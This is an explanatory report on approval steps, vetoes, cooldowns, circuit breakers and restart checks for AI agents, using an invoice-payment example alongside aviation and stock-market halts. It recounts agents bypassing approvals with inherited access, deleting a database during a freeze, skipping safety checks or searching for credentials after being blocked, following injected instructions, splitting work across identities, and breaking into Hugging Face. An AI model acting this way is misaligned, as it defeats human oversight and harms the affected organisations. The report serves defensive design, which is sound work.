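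Podala Narasimha would require approval for only a minority of actions. In live systems, agents could read data freely and propose changes for a person to review later, but they would need approval to make a change directly and could not delete anything. Direct changes would need no approval in a development environment, where mistakes do little harm.

An approval step does not work if the agent can get around it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours in 2025. Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. Podala Narasimha's design guards against this kind of bypass by enforcing the most important rules again at the system the agent is trying to change, so they still apply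 even if the agent reaches it with a stolen credential. A bank could do the same by accepting payments only to accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit.

### Whose instruction counts

An override can conflict with the original task, a company rule or another person's decision, so the software needs an order of precedence. For the invoice agent, a sensible order would be a halt, the company's fixed prohibitions, an authorized person's decision about a particular payment, and then the original task. Text inside an invoice or email would have no authority.

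In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer checks an action against a list of blocked categories, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions that hold even when an employee asks for an exception.

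The order of precedence has to be in software the agent can't change. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent had been instructed to observe the freeze but still had the access needed to break it. Replit's remedies included separating development and production data and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

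It can also be unclear how much a person has authorized. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Holding a specific call for approval avoids this ambiguity, because the person approves one exact action.

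### Resuming the run without repeating the blocked action

The clerk may take an hour to decide, and the harness may restart in the meantime, so the harness has to save the pending call and the record of the run in permanent storage. It also has to list invoice 91 as held. If it listed the invoice as unpaid, the agent might request the payment again, and if it listed the invoice as paid, the supplier might never get the money.

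After a veto, the agent has to be told that a person or rule blocked the action. If it receives only a generic error, it may treat the block as a technical fault and look for a workaround. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent couldn't log in to a service, so it searched the computer for other credentials.

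When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent and instructs it to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. The agent usually continues with something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user for instructions. If no user is present, it ends the process instead. The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't win approval by arguing that an action is safe.

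The instruction not to route around the block still works only if the model follows it. If the clerk vetoes a bank transfer for invoice 91, the agent might pay the same stranger by card or split the $2,000 into two smaller transfers. A veto that covers only the original call would miss both. The gateway should block all payments for invoice 91, and all payments to that account, until the clerk lifts the veto.

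### When automation overrode its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, called MCAS, that kept pushing the plane's nose down after pilots had brought it back up. MCAS activated when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing's manual for pilots did not describe MCAS.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots could raise the nose again with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column would have interrupted automatic adjustments of this kind, but it did not stop MCAS. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

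The plane had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew halted the automation by cutting power to the motor MCAS was using, then adjusted the plane by hand and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 instead overrode MCAS one action at a time.

Halting MCAS, the automated system that was pushing the plane's nose down, did not save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The pilots cut the power to the motor that MCAS controlled, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power to get help from the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again, leading to a crash that killed all 157 people on board.

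Before the US aviation regulator let the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. The new version also can't push the nose down further than pilots can correct by pulling on the column. An agent's override controls similarly need to ensure that a correction persists and that the agent can't do more beforehand than a person can put right afterwards.

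### How people use approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

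Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though people who approve every step also have less reason to interrupt.

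Only some interruptions were corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were adding missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32%. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user had changed the requirements in 5%. Claude itself assigned these categories, and the data come from a single product used mostly for programming.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, which suggests they read plans more closely. Reviewing plans would not have helped in the invoice case, because a plan to pay 240 approved invoices would have looked fine.

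Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. While the testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which replaces the person with an automatic reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

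The human testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer had allowed. If both had checked every command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers that month.

The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command caused damage. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

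### Deferring to a wrong machine and overruling a right one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It also points out that users have to supervise an agent while trying to get something else done.

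*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training. It also cites a study in which people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Many rules nevertheless assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes. In a 2022 article that Perez cites, the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to be in charge. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence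 that the proposed oversight works. The same objection could apply to the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, although the act does warn of automation bias.

People can also reject good advice. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

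The harm done by overruling a correct decision depends on the form of override. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $2,000 each, of which 10 are wrong. A clerk catches five of the wrong payments and mistakenly objects to 20 correct ones. If the clerk can only veto payments, the company saves $10,000 and pays 20 suppliers late. If the clerk can also amend payments, and replaces 20 correct account numbers with wrong ones, the company saves $10,000 but loses $40,000. An amended payment should therefore go through the same checks as the agent's original request.

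Reviewers are most useful if they don't make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this, using deliberately planted errors:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of planted errors that the reviewer misses

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's failures are independent of the agent's. If a clerk misses 30% of planted errors but 60% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 2. The clerk may be relying on the agent's explanation, or on the same faulty supplier file. Ghanem recommends that people form a judgment before they see the machine's answer. The clerk could look up the supplier's account number first, and the gateway could compare it with the agent's.

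### Why asking for more approvals can make a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, *n*, passes a capacity, *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, sending them every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. If the software sent fewer, it allowed too many dangerous actions by itself, and if it sent more, the tired reviewer approved too many.

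An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked for approval of 26%. Even at 26%, the attack began to work when there were more than about 100 harmless actions.

Turan derived these results from an assumption about fatigue and did not test them on people. Anthropic's testers also did worse as requests accumulated, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start. A fresh reviewer may therefore be much less reliable than Turan assumes.

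Under the model, holding only unusual payments works better for the invoice agent. If the gateway held every payment and the clerk had a capacity of 25, the clerk's reliability would have fallen to 20% by payment 91. At that rate, an average of four wrong payments would go through before the clerk caught one. If the gateway held only payments to accounts the company had never paid before, payment 91 could be the first one the clerk saw.

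Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. A company has to settle such differences in its policy so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty.

### Limits authorized in advance

Some decisions can't wait for a person. If a server is sending stolen data to an attacker, the company needs to disconnect it within seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that even where people can supervise an agent effectively, the cost may defeat the purpose of using one.

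Ghanem proposes that people decide earlier. An accountable person authorizes an "action envelope", which defines the kinds of action the machine may take immediately and the limits on them. The organization must be able to reverse every action in the envelope within a time it can tolerate, and people review these actions afterwards. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval. If an action can't wait, the machine doesn't get the ability to take it. Under these rules, an agent could disconnect the server, because somebody can reconnect it, but could not wipe the server's disks.

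In the invoice case, a payment is reversible while it waits in the bank's hour-long queue. The envelope could let the agent add payments to the queue as long as the account number matches the supplier file and no payment exceeds $2,000. Matching account numbers would not catch an error in the file, so a clerk would still have to review the queue. A clerk who can check one payment a minute can check 60 in an hour, so the envelope should allow at most 60 payments, or $120,000, in the queue at once. The run would take about four hours instead of one.

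The limit on the total matters because actions that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. The clerk could easily cancel one queued payment, but might not be able to cancel 240 before the first ones left the bank.

Claude Code's auto mode already works partly this way. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review the edits and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. The automatic reviewer checks only actions such as running commands or contacting outside services.

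Most agent actions might fit into such an envelope. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its public API were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude produced the estimate from individual calls, without the rest of each run, so it would miss cases where a series of reversible steps together had a permanent effect.

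## Cooldown periods and the return to operation

One kind of cooldown holds an agent's payment in a queue for an hour so that a clerk can still cancel it. A company can also limit how fast the agent acts, lock it out after repeated denials, or make it wait before restarting after a halt.

| Device | What has to wait | In the invoice case | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions beyond a set number in a given time | The gateway allows one payment a minute | Wrong payments within the limit |
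| Holding period | Each action, before it takes effect | The bank keeps every payment for 30 minutes | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Lockout | The whole agent, after repeated denials | The gateway blocks the agent for five minutes after denying three payments | Wrong payments that pass the checks |
| Wait before restart | The whole agent, after a halt | The agent stays off until somebody has corrected the supplier file | Faults that the restart checks miss |

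Cooldown periods need a clock that the agent can't reset, but not every design has one. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that trade cryptocurrencies with real money. Their waiting rules are written as instructions to the model. An agent should wait about 40 minutes before buying back a currency it has just sold, and about 20 minutes before repeating a purchase or a sale. The model has to check before every trade whether the rules allow it.

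People should also decide how long cooldowns last and what triggers them. In the blockchain system that Ruan and Zhang propose, agents can set budgets and deadlines for their tasks, but only their human owners can change the thresholds for a freeze.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

A common algorithm for limiting rates is the token bucket, which network engineers use to control traffic:

1. The gateway keeps a count of tokens, called the bucket, which starts full at *b* tokens.
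2. It adds *r* tokens a minute and discards any that don't fit.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the gateway delays the action or rejects it.

In any period of *T* minutes, the agent can use at most the *b* tokens that were in the bucket at the start and the *rT* tokens that arrive during the period:

actions in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*

With a bucket that holds five payments and refills at one a minute, the invoice agent can make at most 65 payments in an hour. It uses up the initial five quickly and then pays one invoice a minute. If an accountant notices the error 20 minutes after payment 91, the agent will have made about 20 wrong payments ($40,000), compared with 80 ($160,000) at its normal speed. However, the full run takes almost four hours instead of one.

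With a simpler limit, such as 60 payments an hour with a counter that resets on the hour, the agent could make 60 payments just before eleven o'clock and another 60 just after, for a total of 120 in two minutes. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at one a minute would allow at most 62 in that time.

If payments vary in size, the bucket should count dollars. Otherwise, a payment of $200,000 uses up one token, just like a payment of $2,000.

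### How long to hold an action

A rate limit reduces the losses that occur before somebody notices an error, but a holding period can prevent them entirely. In the example above, 80 wrong payments had left the bank after 20 minutes at normal speed. If the bank had held each payment for 30 minutes, none would have left by then, and the company would still have had ten minutes to stop the first one.

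The first wrong payment sets the deadline, because it leaves the queue before the others. By then, somebody must have noticed the error and decided to stop the payments, and the stop must have taken effect. No money is lost if:

hold > detection time + decision time + stop latency

Stop latency here is the time from the decision to stop until both the agent and the bank's queue have stopped. If detection takes 20 minutes, the decision five and the stop one, the total is 26 minutes, so a 30-minute hold leaves four minutes to spare. With a 20-minute hold, payments would start leaving six minutes before the stop took effect, and 24 of them ($48,000) would go to strangers.

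Detection time varies, so a hold based on the average will often be too short. If the accountant usually notices a problem within 20 minutes but takes an hour for lunch, a run that starts at noon needs a longer hold. The company could also count only the minutes when somebody is on duty.

A held payment, unlike one that needs approval, goes out if nobody responds in time. Holds therefore suit actions that are usually right, provided somebody checks the queue.

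The length of a delay can vary with the action. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts software that works alongside people by whether it acts at once, after a fixed delay, after a delay it calculates, or only when another participant acknowledges the action. A company paying invoices could release payments to familiar accounts at once, hold payments to new accounts for 30 minutes, lengthen the hold for larger sums, and hold the largest payments until a clerk confirms them.

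Banks use holds against fraud. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, a UK bank can delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has tricked the customer. Banks in Singapore delay a change to the account instead of the payment. When a customer registers a new phone to approve transactions, the phone can't approve any for at least 12 hours, which gives the customer time to notice if a thief registered it. The invoice company could copy this by waiting a day before applying any change to an account number in its supplier file, while still paying unchanged accounts without delay. The wait would help if somebody had edited the file, but it wouldn't prevent a wrong payment if the agent had misread the file.

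A time lock does the same for a blockchain contract, a program that runs on a shared ledger and often controls other people's money. An administrator who wants to change the contract has to publish the exact change and then wait, often for two days or more. During the wait, users can inspect the change and withdraw their money if they object, and the administrator can cancel it. The contract enforces the delay, so even someone who steals the administrator's key has to wait.

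### Lockouts after repeated denials

A gateway can also treat an agent's rejected requests as a sign that something is wrong. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, specifies software that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. The score depends on the kind of action, the sensitivity of what it affects and the agent's recent behavior. A payment starts at 35, for example, and a restricted account adds 45. With the standard settings, the software approves scores up to 39, sends scores from 40 to 69 to a person and denies anything higher. Its cooldown works as follows:

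1. A cooldown begins only after a set number of denials, by default three within ten minutes. Approvals in between don't reset the count.
2. While the cooldown runs, by default for five minutes, the software denies every request from the agent, however harmless.
3. These automatic denials don't count toward another cooldown, so an agent that keeps asking does not lengthen its own lockout.
4. The cooldown ends when the time is up, though the earlier denials can still raise the agent's score for a while.

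Fernandez suggests stricter lockouts for riskier agents. An internal tool that can do little harm might be locked out for two minutes after five denials, a financial agent for ten minutes after two denials, and an agent in critical infrastructure for an hour after a single denial.

In one test, an agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each scoring 35 on its own. A version of the software without memory approved all 500. The full version approved two, sent eight to a person, denied three and blocked the remaining 487 during the cooldown. But Fernandez ran the test with the clock frozen, so old requests never dropped out of the count and the cooldown never ended.

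If the company scored the invoice agent's payments in the same way, no cooldown would begin, because the agent makes only four payments a minute. In the test, the score reached the level for denial partly because the agent had made more than ten requests within a minute. The software would instead send almost every payment from the invoice agent's third onward to a clerk, whether the payment was right or wrong.

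The score also doesn't depend on the amount or the recipient. In a demonstration with the open model DeepSeek-R1 8B, instructions planted in weather data twice led the agent to request a transfer to an attacker, and the software denied both requests. It then denied a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account and, because this was the third denial, locked the agent out for five minutes. Fernandez notes that a real company would put the savings account in a less restricted class, and the software would then refer such a transfer to a person for a decision.

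### What the formal check covered

Fernandez checked the cooldown rules with model checking, in which a program works through every situation a simplified model of a system can reach. The rules were that a cooldown begins only after enough denials, denies every request while it is active, and eventually ends.

The program found no violation in about 3.1 million distinct states, but the model was small, with one agent, three kinds of action, two kinds of resource and room for seven recorded requests over seven time steps. The result that cooldowns end also depends on the assumption that the clock keeps running, and the model left out the parts of the score that depend on context and on the agent's longer history.

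A larger check with two agents stopped unfinished when the disk filled up, after covering almost 4.3 billion states. In those states, no cooldown let a request through or began too early. A smaller run with two agents reported that one of the rules about what must eventually happen had failed, but ran out of memory before it could show how. Fernandez attributes the failure to the model, which had too little room to record both agents' requests. The evidence that a cooldown always ends therefore comes only from the model with one agent. Checks of this kind cannot show whether the agent's requests were rightly denied.

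In *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II*, Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a cooldown to a game-playing agent. The agent's moves go ahead only if enough time has passed and a filter finds no abusive behavior.

### Circuit breakers that test before they close

Fernandez's cooldown ends after a fixed time, whether or not anything has improved. A software circuit breaker adds a test before requests resume. Programmers name its states after an electrical switch, which carries current when it is closed:

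- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts failures. After a set number, such as three in a row, it opens.
- **Open:** The breaker blocks every request for a set time, such as ten minutes.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If one fails, it opens for another ten minutes or longer.

Suppose the gateway compares the name on each account with the supplier's name, blocks any payment where they differ and counts it as a failure. The breaker opens after payment 93. Ten minutes later it tries payment 94, which also fails, so the breaker opens again. The wait may give an overloaded server time to recover, but it does not fix a corrupted supplier file, so the breaker keeps testing every ten minutes until somebody corrects it.

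The test's reliability depends on how the breaker defines success. If the breaker counts a payment as successful whenever the bank accepts it, payment 94 goes to a stranger, the breaker closes and the agent carries on. A trial should also cost little, so the company could pay one cent and ask the supplier whether it arrived.

### What stock markets have learned from halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic pauses. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with market-wide trading halts and have changed the thresholds several times since, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

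| Rules adopted | Fall in a day that triggers a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) or 400 points (19%) | One hour or two hours |
| 1996–97 | 350 points (5.4%) or 550 points (8.5%) | 30 minutes or one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | Up to one hour, up to two hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |

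The percentages for the first two sets of rules are based on the index's level when the exchanges chose them. By October 27, 1997, when the first halt occurred, the index had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds. In May 2010 the index fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered them.

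Individual US stocks have shorter pauses. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, trading in a stock stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. A company with many agents could likewise pause one agent for a few minutes on weak evidence and halt the whole fleet only on stronger evidence.

The market-wide rules were mainly tested in March 2020, when early news of the pandemic caused four halts in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, since prices swung less after trading resumed. But the index fell further after all four halts, and nobody can know what it would have done without them. The group was also made up of exchanges that run the system, and large trading firms advised it.

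The halts did not start at the same time in every market. The exchange for futures on the index stopped futures trading manually after a telephone call, about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had begun.

### Whether traders rush before a halt

A pause could make a panic worse if traders hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about how often it occurs.

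In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model of a market to predict that as prices near the threshold for a halt, they swing more and trading increases, which makes a halt more likely. They report that real trading data fit this prediction. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a few stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the whole market was close to a halt.

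*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite in 3,271 pauses on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, whether or not traders knew where the threshold was. The pauses were brief, however, so traders had less to lose by waiting than they would before a market-wide halt.

Accounts differ even on the four US trading halts of March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. That could happen without a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, because a crashing market may fall faster anyway.

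The clearest failure was in China, where the exchanges introduced halts in January 2016 and suspended them within days. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts of January 4 and 7 added to the market's swings. As in New York in 1997, the second threshold was close to the first and ended trading for the day, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly.

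An agent with a deadline could have a similar reason to hurry if it can see that it is about to reach a limit, and it might send all its remaining payments at once. A token bucket prevents this because its limit applies regardless of the deadline. A company that uses several thresholds should also space them far enough apart that people can respond to the first before the agent reaches the next.

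### How cooldowns fail

An agent, or somebody who controls several, can avoid a limit by dividing the work among several identities. If each identity has its own token bucket, *N* identities can together take *N*(*b* + *rT*) actions in time *T*. Fernandez found that each identity got two requests approved before the software began sending further requests to a person, so five identities got ten. At that rate, 120 identities could pay all 240 invoices without review.

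The company can prevent this by putting one limit on the bank account that all the agents share, but then a busy agent can block the others. A version of Fernandez's software had a similar problem with a single agent's different tasks. After the agent made 11 harmless requests to read data within a minute, the software denied an unrelated payment that it would otherwise have referred to a person. The next version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, which fixes this problem but not the one with multiple identities.

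A lockout also depends on denials, so an agent that knows the rules can avoid it by keeping every request below the threshold. To detect this, Fernandez monitors the share of requests that the software denies or sends to a person. In a simulated attack, this share fell from 70% to zero as the agent learned to avoid the rules, and the monitor raised an alarm when the share had fallen to 57%. Such a fall can also mean that the agent is behaving better, so somebody has to investigate it.

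When a cooldown ends, all the waiting work may go ahead at once. After a five-minute lockout, the invoice agent has 20 payments waiting. If the gateway releases them together, the clerk has to check 20 payments in the time usually available for one. The gateway can spread them out with a token bucket that starts empty. If many agents had the same lockout, a random delay before each one returns keeps their combined requests from overwhelming the bank.

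Cooldowns can also delay actions that would limit the damage. Fernandez's lockout denies every request, so an agent can't record a payment it has just made or cancel one it has just discovered was a mistake. People need a separate way to do both, and a request to cancel a payment should never have to wait behind other payments.

Time locks have caused the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound, a blockchain lending service, began giving some users far too many of its own tokens and put tokens worth about $80 million at risk. Nobody could stop the payments immediately, because any correction had to go through the usual vote and waiting period, which took about a week.

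Exempting urgent actions solves this but creates another way around the cooldown. The cryptocurrency agents in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* may skip the wait for trades that require immediate action or that a preset condition has triggered. If the model decides which trades qualify, it could classify any trade as urgent, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. It is safer for people to list a few exempt actions in advance, such as canceling a payment or disconnecting a server, and for the gateway to check whether an action is on the list.

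### What to check before an agent resumes

After a halt, the passage of time is a poor reason to restart. The accountant in the invoice case should first establish that:

1. Somebody has found the cause and corrected it. The account numbers in the supplier file should match a source other than the file, such as the suppliers' own invoices.
2. Every payment has a known outcome. The company's records should agree with the bank's, and no old payments should remain in a queue.
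3. The agent starts without the corrupted data. Its saved record of the run may still contain the wrong account numbers, so a new session is safer than a resumed one.
4. Credentials and approvals from the halted run no longer work.
5. The gateway would now catch the same fault. The company can test this by sending it copies of payments 91 to 100 with no money attached, and confirming that it blocks all ten.

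An authorized person should then approve the restart, and the record should include who approved it and what they checked.

Even then, the agent should return in stages, as Waymo's cars did after the power failure and as Claude Fable 5 did after its withdrawal in June 2026. The invoice agent could begin by preparing payments without sending them, then make ten payments with a clerk's approval for each, then make one payment a minute with a 30-minute hold, and finally return to its normal speed. These stages resemble the levels of freedom that Podala Narasimha recommends for agents in general, but here the agent moves up a level only after the previous level has gone well. After any new error, it should return to the first stage.

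A short trial can miss a fault that affects only some payments. If a share *q* of payments is wrong, at random, the chance that *n* trial payments are all correct is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If half the payments are wrong, a trial of ten payments will miss the fault only about once in a thousand times. If one in 50 is wrong, it will miss the fault 82% of the time, and the company would need to test 149 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The trial should also include invoices from the part of the run that failed. The original fault began at payment 91, so a trial on the first ten invoices would have found nothing.

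Stock exchanges restart in stages as well. They reopen each stock with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and matches them at a single price. Since October 2020, futures on the main US indexes have resumed trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives traders some idea of prices before the stocks reopen. Individual stocks may still have to pause again after they reopen. More did so after the halt on March 16, 2020, than after the other three. That halt came one second after the market opened, before most large stocks had traded.

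Practice seems to make it easier to resume after a halt. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group attributes this partly to what traders had learned from the earlier halts, although prices also fell more slowly that day, which made reopening easier. US exchanges test the system four times a year, and the group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test. Each firm would have to confirm that it had received, or tried to receive, the messages to halt and resume, and that it could send orders afterwards. A company that rehearses only the halt may find out during a real incident that its agent doesn't respond to the order to resume, or that it pays the same invoices twice when it restarts.

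## Stopping an agent that someone else runs

A company can halt its own agent at the harness, the gateway or the credential. People outside the company usually control none of these. In the invoice case, the bank sees the payments but can't reach the harness that requests them, and a stranger who receives $2,000 may not know that an agent sent it. Much the same is true of a website whose data an agent is copying, a company whose servers an agent is attacking and a government that wants an agent stopped. They may not know who runs the agent or which model it uses.

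An outsider can refuse the agent's requests, ask the model's provider to cut off the agent's access, leave written instructions for it to stop, or try to shut off the network, chips or power it depends on. Broader measures tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the agent.

### Blocking accounts and addresses

The narrowest measure is to block the one account the agent uses. As with revoking a credential, this also stops anything else that shares the account, such as payroll.

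A website that doesn't require a login may be able to identify an agent only by its network address. Everyone in an office or many customers of a cloud service may share one address, so blocking it can lock out legitimate visitors. The agent's operator can also switch to a new account or address, and the website then has to identify the agent again.

### How Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents

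In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals.

Hugging Face ended the agents' access without knowing who was responsible. It closed the weaknesses they had exploited, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens, which made work for people the agents may never have affected.

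Blocking addresses would have been a poor substitute. The agents worked from many short-lived environments, and some of their activity passed through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that runs code for other businesses. Modal says that its platform was not compromised and that no other customers' work was affected. Blocking all traffic from Modal would have cut off those customers too, and the agents could have continued from elsewhere.

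Finding out who ran the agents took longer than shutting them out. The dates below come from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, according to its co-founder Thomas Wolf |
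| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |
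| 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the family of internal models involved and locked their weights |
| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model at issue |
| 29 | OpenAI found another copy of a model from that family still in use and shut it down |

Attribution therefore took a week from the end of the intrusion and nine days from its start. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to July 9, which would make it 11 days from the start. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents, Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to Reuters. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

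Hugging Face's measures protected only its own systems. On July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, agents in a separate test gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Only OpenAI could stop those agents at their source, and it had not yet connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Speed was also a problem for the victim, Hugging Face. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

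### Asking the provider to cut service

A victim who knows which company serves the model can ask that company to cut off the agent. The provider can revoke a single customer's key, but the victim usually doesn't know which key the agent uses. The victim has to supply the times and contents of the agent's requests and hope that the provider can match them to a customer. The provider must also check the complaint, because a competitor could file a false one to shut down a legitimate agent.

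In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face had no provider to ask until July 20. It didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial service or running a model on its own machines.

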